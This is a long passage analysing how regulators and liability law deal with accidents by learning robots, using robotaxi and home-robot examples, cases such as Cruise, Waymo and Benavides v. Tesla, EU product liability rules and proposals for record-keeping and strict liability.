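After release, authorities need to find out what went wrong. Before 2021 NHTSA often learned of crashes involving automated vehicles from the press or the police. Companies now have to report certain crashes, and the agency received 517 reports involving automated driving systems between mid-June and the end of 2025. NHTSA says its follow-up had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. One investigation concerns how cars from the robotaxi developer Avride change lanes and respond to other vehicles and to stationary objects that partly block the lane ahead. The reporting rule covers only crashes, so a robotaxi could repeatedly make pedestrians jump back without the company having to report it.

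A recall can correct a robot's behaviour as well as its parts. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because their software could let them pass stopped school buses with flashing lights. Waymo had already updated the cars in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 incidents that school year, including some after Waymo changed the software. The case shows that a company can update a frozen fleet quickly but should confirm in traffic that the update worked. Waymo did not attribute the behaviour to preference learning.

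Suspending a permit is faster and harsher. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling out of traffic is usually right after a minor crash, but here it made her injuries worse.

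Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The department considered the cars unsafe for public use and said that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

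California divided release into stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. These stages did not prevent the Cruise accident, which happened less than two months after state regulators allowed the company to expand its paid service in San Francisco. But they let the state remove the driverless cars without banning tests with a safety driver. A manufacturer's own plan should likewise allow it to withdraw unsupervised robots while continuing supervised tests, and should require staff to give the authority all recordings of a serious crash immediately.

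No comparable permit exists for most home robots. A consumer safety agency can seek a recall, but without a permit to restrict, it cannot order a manufacturer to return to supervised use.

### Whether to release early

The case for early release is strongest for cars, because human drivers kill so many people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled many possible futures, varying how quickly the cars spread and improved. Early release saved more lives in most of these futures, and in some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades.

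Suppose automated cars could replace 10 billion miles of human driving a year. At the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 110 deaths. Cars that were 10% safer would cause 99, so each year of delay would mean 11 more deaths. But the manufacturer may be wrong about how safe its cars are. If they are 20% more dangerous than human drivers, they will cause 132 deaths a year, 22 more than human drivers would. If these are the only two possibilities, full release saves lives on average only when the chance that the cars are safer exceeds two in three.

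Kalra's earlier work with Paddock on test mileage implies that a manufacturer can't establish a 10% improvement in the death rate before release. A limited release can provide evidence from injuries instead. Human drivers would have about 377 injury crashes in 100 million miles, according to the benchmark Waymo uses. Cars 10% safer would have about 339, and cars 20% more dangerous about 452, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Waymo drove that distance in roughly half a year in early 2026. Staging has a drawback if the cars are safer, since people continue to drive the other 9.9 billion miles, but it avoids risking 22 extra deaths a year on an untested estimate.

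Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and other critics object that future benefits do not justify exposing people to avoidable risk now. Pedestrians, unlike robotaxi passengers, have not chosen to take that risk. They have not agreed to human drivers' mistakes either, so lack of consent alone cannot rule out a car that makes everyone safer. The objection is much stronger when total deaths fall but pedestrians face a higher risk, or when the company could have prevented the harm with a few more months of testing.

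Early accidents can also set a technology back. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a home robot that has to feed hungry children but finds the fridge empty. It cooks the family cat because it accounts for the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Russell thinks one such incident could end the home robot industry, a risk that gives companies a strong commercial reason to make sure their robots infer preferences correctly.

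Cruise's collapse supports this only in part. One accident and the company's handling of it led to the end of a large robotaxi business, but Waymo kept operating and grew. The public and regulators can apparently distinguish between companies, at least when one has a long record. Home robot makers do not yet have such records, so an early accident could damage them all.

Kalra and Groves's argument applies poorly to home robots because it depends on replacing a dangerous activity. Most people carry tea across a room without hurting anyone, and a year's delay would mainly inconvenience them. A robot may also add risk by making deliveries that nobody would otherwise have made. Early release improves cars faster because a fix for one can protect the whole fleet, but a correction to one household's learned preferences may be useless in another.

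The exception is people for whom fetching things is dangerous. Falls killed about 41,000 Americans aged 65 or over in 2023, and a robot that carried things for a frail owner might prevent some of these deaths. It might also cause falls by passing too close or leaving objects on the floor. A manufacturer could test which effect is larger by choosing its first users at random from a waiting list of people at high risk and comparing their injuries with those of people still waiting. If the robot reduced the share of people who fall during a year from 50% to 40%, a trial with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

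## Deciding who is liable after an accident

A careful staged release will not prevent every injury, and liability law determines who pays for those that occur. Two examples show how it deals with accidents in which every part of the robot worked as built but the preference estimate was wrong. In the first, the home robot rushes a full mug of tea past a visiting toddler because its owner likes tea hot, and it scalds the child. In the second, the robotaxi moves off after a short wait, as its raters preferred, and hits a pedestrian who steps out while looking at a phone.

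Neither victim bought the machine or agreed to its terms of use, so they have to rely on product liability, which concerns the machine, or negligence, which concerns somebody's conduct. For motor vehicles, some countries also allow a claim against the car's keeper or insurer.

### The scalded child under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* imposes strict liability for injuries from defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). A 1985 directive still governs robots sold earlier.

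The child, represented by a parent, can sue the robot's manufacturer. If another company supplied a defective preference model as a component, the child can sue that company too, and recover the whole amount from either. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable, so a family in Hamburg does not have to sue a company in California. The directive does not cover the robot's owner, but the family could sue the owner for negligence under national law.

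The child has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. The robot is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court has to consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. In the recitals, which guide how the articles are interpreted, the European Union adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

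The recitals also set an objective standard based on what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a robot can be defective even if its preference model reproduces its owner's wishes perfectly. A warning in the manual against using the robot near children would not be enough, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes lapses of concentration and the way children behave.

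Causation is easier to show here than in many product cases. In the earlier example, a fast delivery past the toddler had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a scald, and a slow one had a 1 in 1,000 chance. About nine in ten scalds on fast deliveries would therefore not have happened at the slow speed. If hurrying had raised the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, only a third of the scalds would be due to the speed, and the child would probably fail to prove that the speed caused the injury.

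### Getting the evidence

The family cannot read the robot's preference model, and the manufacturer has little reason to help. Once the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. It can also require the manufacturer to compile its data into a form a non-specialist can understand.

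The directive then helps the child with several presumptions, each of which the manufacturer may rebut.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Example for the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It withholds the log of learned preferences |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Learning has changed a safety setting in a hazardous way, which EU machinery law forbids from January 2027 |
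| An obvious malfunction causes the damage in foreseeable use | A defect | The gripper opens and drops the mug |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | The robot carries tea too fast, and someone gets scalded |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two the claimant has shown to be likely | Proof would require explaining the inner workings of the preference model |

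The last presumption matters most for preference errors. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult. The child does not have to explain how the model works to rely on the presumption, but still has to show that a defect is likely. An expert could do this by running the same delivery 20 times with a toddler-sized dummy beside the route and 20 times without one. If the robot's speed is the same in both sets of runs, the court has good evidence of a dangerous pattern of behavior without anyone having to examine the model.

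A manufacturer can disclose only the evidence it has. A product that lacks legally required logging equipment is presumed defective, but no EU law requires a home robot to log every learned preference. A manufacturer could therefore record nothing. This would hide the habit, but it would also make proof harder, which would strengthen the child's case for the last presumption.

### The manufacturer's defences

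The manufacturer would most naturally argue that the robot was safe when sold and became dangerous afterwards. The directive generally allows this defence, but not for defects caused by software within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. Even if a robot never receives updates, the child could argue that the defect existed at the time of sale, in a learning process that could produce the habit.

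To use the state-of-the-art defence, the manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what its own engineers knew. The relevant period can extend for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so later research may count against the manufacturer. The defence looks weak here because Ng and Russell described the ambiguity of inferred rewards in 2000, and a test with copies trained in simulated households would probably have exposed the habit.

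Compliance with a voluntary standard such as ISO 13482 is not a complete defence either, because the exemption covers only defects that result from obeying legal requirements. A clause in the owner's contract cannot limit the child's claim.

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market. Learning could restart that period if it modifies the robot substantially. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the robot's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. A manufacturer that assessed hurried deliveries in advance would avoid the restart, but the assessment would show that it knew of the danger.

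### Which states have adopted the rules

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. The table is based on *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, except that Germany is now in the first row. The German parliament passed its act in October, after the survey, and the new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

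| Status | States |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law in late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps in late summer | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress in late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

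Some states in the lower rows of the table have since taken further steps. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria held a consultation on a draft until 12 November but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

Delay matters because a victim cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses out may have a claim against the state. A child scalded in Vienna could therefore find it harder to win compensation than one scalded in Munich by the same model of robot.

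National laws will also differ in substance. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-the-art defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last presumption in the earlier table easier to obtain. The directive does not clearly permit the softer wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

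### The struck pedestrian in Germany and Britain

A pedestrian hit by the robotaxi in Germany would seldom need to prove a defect. The road traffic act makes a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it on their own account, strictly liable for injuries from the vehicle's operation. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a bad preference estimate would not qualify. The pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. For deaths and injuries that occur while the car drives itself, the act limits this liability to €10 million per accident, twice the usual limit.

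The pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce the payment, and the insurer would probably cite the phone as evidence of it. German law generally does not hold children under ten responsible for carelessness in accidents with motor vehicles.

Once the insurer has paid, it can take over the pedestrian's product liability claim and sue the manufacturer. The preference model would then become the main issue. The EU directive treats making a product for one's own use as manufacturing, so it covers a company that builds robotaxis only for its own service. The claimant could cite the EU regulation on automated vehicles, which requires the car to anticipate critical situations with pedestrians. If the car did not meet that requirement, the court would presume that it was defective.

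Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 also makes the insurer pay first. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, who do not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then seek its money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It may refuse or limit payment to an insured person who altered the software in breach of the policy or failed to install a safety-critical update, but an injured pedestrian could still claim.

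Paying victims first can make safety problems harder to find. If one company builds, runs and insures the robotaxis, it has nobody else to sue. It may settle every claim without a court examining how long its cars wait for pedestrians, and regulators would have to find any unsafe pattern in other ways.

Neither country's motor rules apply to the home robot. In Germany the toddler would rely on the new product liability act. In Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it has no equivalent of the EU's rules on learning and presumptions. In both countries the toddler could also sue the owner for negligence.

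### What an American claimant has to prove

American product liability is mostly state law, and it distinguishes between manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, much like a fault in the engineering sense. The robotaxi's short wait is a design question, because every car in the fleet runs the planner the company intended to release.

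The home robot is harder to classify. If 50 robots out of 10,000 have learned to hurry past toddlers, those 50 differ from the rest, as badly made units would, but they learned the way the manufacturer designed them to. The child's lawyer should therefore challenge the design of the learning process.

Many states use two tests for a design defect. Under one, the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows how a claimant can fail by relying on that test alone. A boy aged two and a half climbed into his mother's new Tesla Model X while the key fob was inside. He shifted it into drive and pressed the accelerator, and the car pinned her against a wall. She argued that ordinary people expect a toddler to be unable to drive a car.

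The court held that the test did not apply. The test is for products about which ordinary users share minimum safety assumptions, such as that a bus should have a bar to hold on sharp turns, or that a car should not explode at a stoplight. The trial judge had accepted that the mother "may be right" that the car was defective, but the mother lost because she had given up the alternative test.

The scalded child has a better argument, since ordinary people would expect a robot carrying hot tea to slow down beside a toddler. The manufacturer would reply that ordinary people do not know how a learning robot should balance speed against other risks. The child should use both tests. The pedestrian should too, because a jury knows how a careful driver behaves at a crossing but may not know how a planner chooses among thousands of possible paths.

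The alternative is the risk-utility test, which compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. In California, the claimant has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and disadvantages for consumers. Florida requires more of the claimant, who has to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

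### A reasonable alternative to a learned reward

An alternative design for a mechanical product might add a guard or use a stronger bolt. In the robotaxi case, the pedestrian could propose collecting new ratings with the phone highlighted, adding a separate safety score, or setting a longer minimum wait as a hard limit.

The longer wait is by far the easiest to prove. An expert can add it to the same planner, replay the accident and show that the car would have stayed put. To test new ratings, the expert would need the original clips and a lot of computing to retrain the planner. The manufacturer could then object that the retrained planner behaves differently at other crossings, so nobody knows whether it is safer overall. If a claimant proposes only "a better reward function", the jury has no specific alternative to assess.

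The earlier figures for the fleet show how the comparison might work. The error causes about 22 collisions a year among 60,000 daily encounters with distracted pedestrians. Waiting two seconds longer each time would delay each of the 2,000 cars by a minute a day, or about 12,000 hours a year for the whole fleet. If this prevented 20 of the 22 collisions, it would add about 600 hours of delay for each collision prevented. At $20 an hour that is $12,000, far less than a serious injury costs. To justify the shorter wait, the manufacturer would need strong evidence that waiting longer causes other harm, such as drivers behind swerving around the stationary car.

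An explicit reward function can make this comparison awkward for a manufacturer because it puts the trade-off in numbers. In the home robot example, the robot loses 0.1 points for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a scald. It would therefore accept one additional scald to save slightly more than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. A jury would probably find that exchange rate shocking, even if no engineer chose it. A planner with its preferences built into its policy has no explicit exchange rate, although tests of its behaviour could reveal an implicit one.

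Florida judges a design by the technical knowledge and other circumstances at the time of manufacture. If the manufacturer built the car in 2026 and sent it the planner in 2028, the two sides may disagree about which date counts. The planner's release date makes more sense, because the manufacturer could have used everything known by then.

### Negligence and warnings

A negligence claim concerns what the company did. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Michael v. FCA US LLC* (2023) explains for Arizona law, strict liability focuses on the quality of the product. For negligent design, the claimant has to prove that the manufacturer acted unreasonably in light of the foreseeable risk. One well-known way to judge this, from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand, is to call an omission careless if

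B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Checking whether 300 raters noticed the phone might take a week. A company that skipped the check despite a series of near misses at crossings would be in a weak position. One that ran the check and acted on the results might defeat a negligence claim and still lose under strict liability.

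People who did not make the robot can also be liable for negligence. The pedestrian could sue the robotaxi's operator for running cars at a crossing with a known problem, and the toddler could sue an owner who saw the robot nearly spill tea on another child and did nothing.

A claim for failure to warn suits the home robot better than the robotaxi, because a robotaxi company has no practical way to warn every pedestrian. Manufacturers generally do not have to warn about obvious dangers. The danger of hot tea is obvious, but an owner would not guess that thanking the robot for a hot cup could make it hurry past a visitor. The manufacturer should warn the owner when the robot forms this habit, because the owner may never read a general warning in the manual.

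### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on automated driving, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned driver assistance, and nobody argued that the car had learned a bad estimate of what people want.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

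The owner's manual restricted Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane county roads. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he often restored Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his access. But McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided or lessened the crash.

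In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the court dismissed the manufacturing claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car departed from its intended design, according to an analysis by WSHB, a defence law firm. The design and warning claims went to trial. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check the driver's attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

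In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技 (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Insurance Journal reported that in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

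Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to set the verdict aside or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would reduce the total to about $172 million.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that the three alternatives were not standard in 2019, that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false stops and rear-end collisions, and that such verdicts discourage useful safety features. The argument about false stops has some merit, and a robotaxi maker could use it to oppose a very long minimum wait. It is a weaker objection to blocking Autopilot on roads that the manual already excluded.

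Tesla had stated the conditions its system was designed for without enforcing them, and its own records showed repeated misuse. Both facts would matter in a case about learned preferences. A home robot's manufacturer would face similar criticism if its manual ruled out delivering hot drinks near children but the robot did so anyway, or if its data showed hundreds of parents pulling children out of the way.

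### Who answers for a traffic offence

Compensation is separate from punishment. Traffic law usually punishes the driver, and a robotaxi has none. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver to cite.

California has since changed its law so that, from July 2026, an officer can issue the manufacturer a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance instead of a conventional ticket. The notice goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit. That threat probably deters a company with thousands of cars more than a fine of a few hundred dollars would. If the department compares notices across the fleet, it could also detect a preference error sooner than it would from crashes. For example, forty notices in one month for rolling through stop signs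 would point to a fault in the planner.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives. The regulator can order the entity to correct the car's behaviour, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime.

The Act also protects the *user-in-charge*, a person in the car who could take control but does not have to drive while the system is on. A robotaxi's passengers are not users-in-charge. A user-in-charge cannot normally be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but this immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. They also keep other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

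German fines for moving offences depend on identifying a driver. For driverless cars, the road traffic act gives separate duties to the keeper, the manufacturer and a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely or approve manoeuvres it proposes. Authorities can punish breaches of those duties or withdraw the car's operating permit.

An offence can help an injured pedestrian's claim, since many American states treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence or even proof of it. But the robotaxi at the crossing may have broken no rule. German law requires drivers to give way at a marked crossing to anyone who recognisably wants to cross, so a breach would depend on whether a person standing there with a phone recognisably wants to. The raters made that judgement too casually.

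### When the owner taught the robot

The home robot hurried because its owner had rewarded hurrying, which is a good reason to hold the owner partly responsible. Unlike the manufacturer, the owner knows that a toddler visits on Sundays. The owner also benefits from the fast delivery. If owners were never liable for accidents caused by habits they encouraged, they would have less reason to correct a robot that frightens visitors. Customers who want only slow deliveries would also help pay for other people's accidents through the price of the robot.

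American courts are used to dividing fault in this way. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned two thirds of the fault to a driver who had overridden his car's speed limit. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which another Tesla hit a Texas home and killed a woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

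The argument against shifting responsibility to the owner is that teaching a robot differs from pressing a pedal. The owner thanked the robot for hot tea, which is not careless. The manufacturer's software turned the thanks into a rule about speed and applied it to a situation where the owner had never expressed a preference. The owner could not inspect the rule, but the manufacturer could have limited it, tested it or asked about it. A customer's changes to a product also do not always protect its maker from liability. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded.

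The EU directive is largely consistent with this second view. A product remains within its manufacturer's control when the manufacturer authorises someone else to modify it, and selling a robot that learns from its owner looks like authorisation. The manufacturer could cite the recitals, under which it does not consent to a third-party component merely because its product can accept one, but the comparison is weak because learning from the owner is the robot's advertised function. An owner who teaches a robot at home does not become its manufacturer, even after a substantial modification, unless they then supply it or put it into service commercially.

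Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. It cannot reduce compensation because of a third party's actions. An injured toddler is not responsible for the robot's owner or for a parent who looked away, so the toddler receives full compensation. The manufacturer can then seek a contribution from the owner if national law allows it.

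The table compares this with a state such as Florida, where each defendant normally pays only its own share. The losses are 100,000 in either currency.

| Injured person | Fault of the owner | Under the EU directive | In a state with separate shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler | 20% | Manufacturer pays 100,000 and may seek 20,000 from the owner | Manufacturer pays 80,000; the family has to seek 20,000 from the owner |
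| Owner | 20% | Manufacturer may pay 80,000 | Manufacturer pays 80,000 |
| Owner | 60% | Court may reduce the payment to 40,000 or refuse it | Usually nothing |

The last row reflects the rule in most states that a claimant who was mainly to blame gets nothing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the split in *Benavides* would have left McGee with nothing in most states if he had sued. In the toddler's case, the owner may be a grandparent, and many families would give up the 20,000 rather than sue one. The European rule protects the child better because the manufacturer, rather than the family, has to pursue the owner or the owner's insurer.

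The fairest way to divide liability depends on what the owner knew and could control. The manufacturer should remain responsible for habits the robot picked up without the owner's knowledge, and for praise or corrections whose wider effects the owner could not foresee. An owner who selects a named style, such as one of Tesla's speed profiles, makes a more deliberate choice, but the manufacturer should still be liable if the style itself is unsafe.

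Responsibility shifts substantially to the owner only when the owner makes an informed choice about the actual danger. If the robot asks, "A small child is near my route. Should I slow down?" and the owner says no, the owner is clearly careless. The manufacturer is still partly to blame, because it could have made the robot always slow down near children instead of offering a choice. An owner who disables the safety filter with unauthorised software deserves most of the blame, unless the manufacturer knew that this was common and made it easy.

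Accepting a general click-through agreement should not count as an informed choice, because the agreement mentions possible risks from learning without identifying the danger to the child. If such agreements shifted liability, every manufacturer would use one, and none would have to improve its learning process.

### Records to keep

A court can apply these distinctions only if it can find out what the machine had learned and what its user had done. Disputes over Tesla's records show how hard that can be. In *Benavides*, Tesla challenged the technical extraction used to recover crash data that the plaintiffs relied on (Hoodline, 2026). In another Florida case, the family has asked the court to rule in its favour because it says Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests (Law360, *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD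 was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in a third case, Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median and killed a man, but the record contained redactions.

A manufacturer of either machine should keep the following.

| Record | What it should contain | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact planner or learned settings in control, in a form that engineers can run again | Whether the machine repeats the behaviour |
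| Preference data | For the robotaxi, the clips, the raters' instructions and their answers; for the home robot, each learned preference and the events behind it | Whether the evidence was poor or the model generalised it badly |
| User settings | The style chosen, each warning or question shown, the reply, and the time | Whether the owner knew of the danger and accepted it |
| Filter actions | Each proposed action near a person, and whether the filter allowed, changed or blocked it | Whether a hard limit was missing, too weak or broken |
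| Human control | Pedal and steering inputs, stop commands, and anything a remote operator did | Who was in control |
| Known problems | Failed tests, near misses, complaints and the decisions that followed | Whether the company acted reasonably |

The record of filter actions should include the times when the filter did not intervene. If the record shows that the robotaxi waited exactly two seconds and the filter allowed it to go, the filter worked and the two-second minimum was too short. Without that entry, the manufacturer could not rule out a broken filter.

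Most of these records are small. Recording speed, position and filter decisions ten times a second, at 50 bytes a reading, takes about 43 megabytes a day. Video takes far more space and intrudes on the privacy of everyone in the home, so the robot could overwrite it after a day or two unless somebody reports an accident. The manufacturer should keep released models and the data behind them for at least ten years after it sells the last machine that uses them, to match the EU's normal limit on claims, which extends to as much as 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

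A home robot also has to stop learning when an accident happens. If it keeps learning after the scald, it treats the owner's shouts as a correction and carries tea slowly by the next morning. An expert who tests it a month later would see only the careful behavior. The manufacturer should therefore save a copy of the learned preferences as soon as anyone presses the stop button or reports an injury, and give the injured person's expert access to a robot that runs that copy.

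## Choosing liability and insurance rules for the future

Liability rules affect what companies do before an accident and who pays after it, and these two aims can conflict. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser note in *When Engineering Meets Economics* that a fault rule can give companies good reasons to take care but leave people uncompensated when accidents still happen. A legislature also has to consider whether a rule would keep useful robots off the market.

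### What a $40 test is worth

Suppose a test of the home robot's preference model costs $40 per robot and cuts the chance that the robot causes a $1 million injury during the year from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Expected harm falls by $80, from $100 to $20, so the test is worth its price. Whether the manufacturer buys it depends on the costs it expects to bear itself.

| Rule | Cost per robot without the test | Cost per robot with the test | Manufacturer's choice |
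|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 | $40 + $20 = $60 | Test |
| Negligence, if the court can see that the company skipped the test | $100 | $40 | Test |
| Negligence, if the court cannot see it | $0 | $40 | Skip |

Strict liability works here even if the court doesn't know the test exists. Under negligence, running the test saves money only if courts would discover that it was skipped in more than 40% of cases, because 40% of $100 is $40.

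A company can easily omit a preference test without anyone noticing. If it shows a court many tests but none involving toddlers, the judge would need to know a good deal about learned rewards to ask why. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that courts lack the information to set the right standard for many engineering decisions, such as whether a car's sensors should detect black ice. Strict liability gives the manufacturer a financial reason to look for every precaution worth its cost. Driving logs help only partly, because they record how the car behaved but not which tests the company skipped.

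### Judging the machine against a careful person

William Widen and Philip Koopman would keep negligence but have the court examine the driving instead of the engineering. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal category called the "computer driver". If the computer drives negligently, the manufacturer pays, with the usual reductions if the injured person was also careless. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes a statute that compares the computer with an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. When a car hands control back to a person, the statute also sets a period during which that person cannot be legally blamed for a crash.

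This avoids much of the difficulty with hidden tests. The pedestrian at the crossing would have to show only that an attentive driver would have waited, and no expert would need to retrain the planner. In the $40 example, suppose a careful person would have avoided the same share of the injuries with or without the test. The test then reduces the manufacturer's liability by that share of $80, so it pays for itself if the share is more than half. Widen and Koopman's proposal covers vehicles, but a legislature could extend it to homes, because a jury can easily judge whether a careful adult would hurry past a toddler with a full mug.

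The main objection to holding a machine only to a human standard is that it can often do better than a person. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. They think a human driver would probably have hit her too, because the road was unlit. But the car's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. If a court held the car only to the standard of a human driver, the company might owe nothing.

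In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) would keep product liability for its more usual role, so a family could still sue over the disabled brakes. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice it brings back the expensive engineering dispute in the very accidents where the machine should have outperformed a person.

### Strict liability and who receives the money

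Unlike most current product law, strict manufacturer liability does not require the injured person to prove a defect. Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has argued for a comprehensive version called "enterprise liability".

Marchant and Bazzi explain why manufacturers worry about liability even under existing law. Automated cars can avoid so many crashes that when one does crash, a lawyer can nearly always argue that it should have avoided the crash. In 2017 a motorcyclist hit a General Motors test car in San Francisco, and General Motors settled his claim even though the police report blamed only him. Marchant and Bazzi also expect juries to be harsh on unfamiliar AI and to award larger punitive damages. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 injuries and car makers pay for 20 of them. If robotaxis cause only 200 injuries but their makers pay for all of them, the makers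 pay for ten times as many injuries even though the total has fallen by 80%. Fear of these costs could delay the introduction of cars that would save lives.

The reply is that drivers and their insurers used to pay for most of the other 980 injuries. Robotaxi passengers no longer buy that insurance, so the company can recover its liability costs through fares and still offer a cheaper service overall. This reply doesn't apply to punitive damages far above the harm done. A legislature worried about innovation could cap those without reducing compensation.

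Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, finds a different flaw. Suppose two automated cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, so each ends up $25,000 worse off, just as they would with no liability at all. Holding manufacturers strictly liable has the same effect, because buyers are compensated for their losses but manufacturers pass the costs on to them. Shavell proposes that the responsible party pay the state instead of the victim. Each owner then bears a $25,000 loss and a $25,000 payment, which gives buyers a reason to demand safer cars and travel less.

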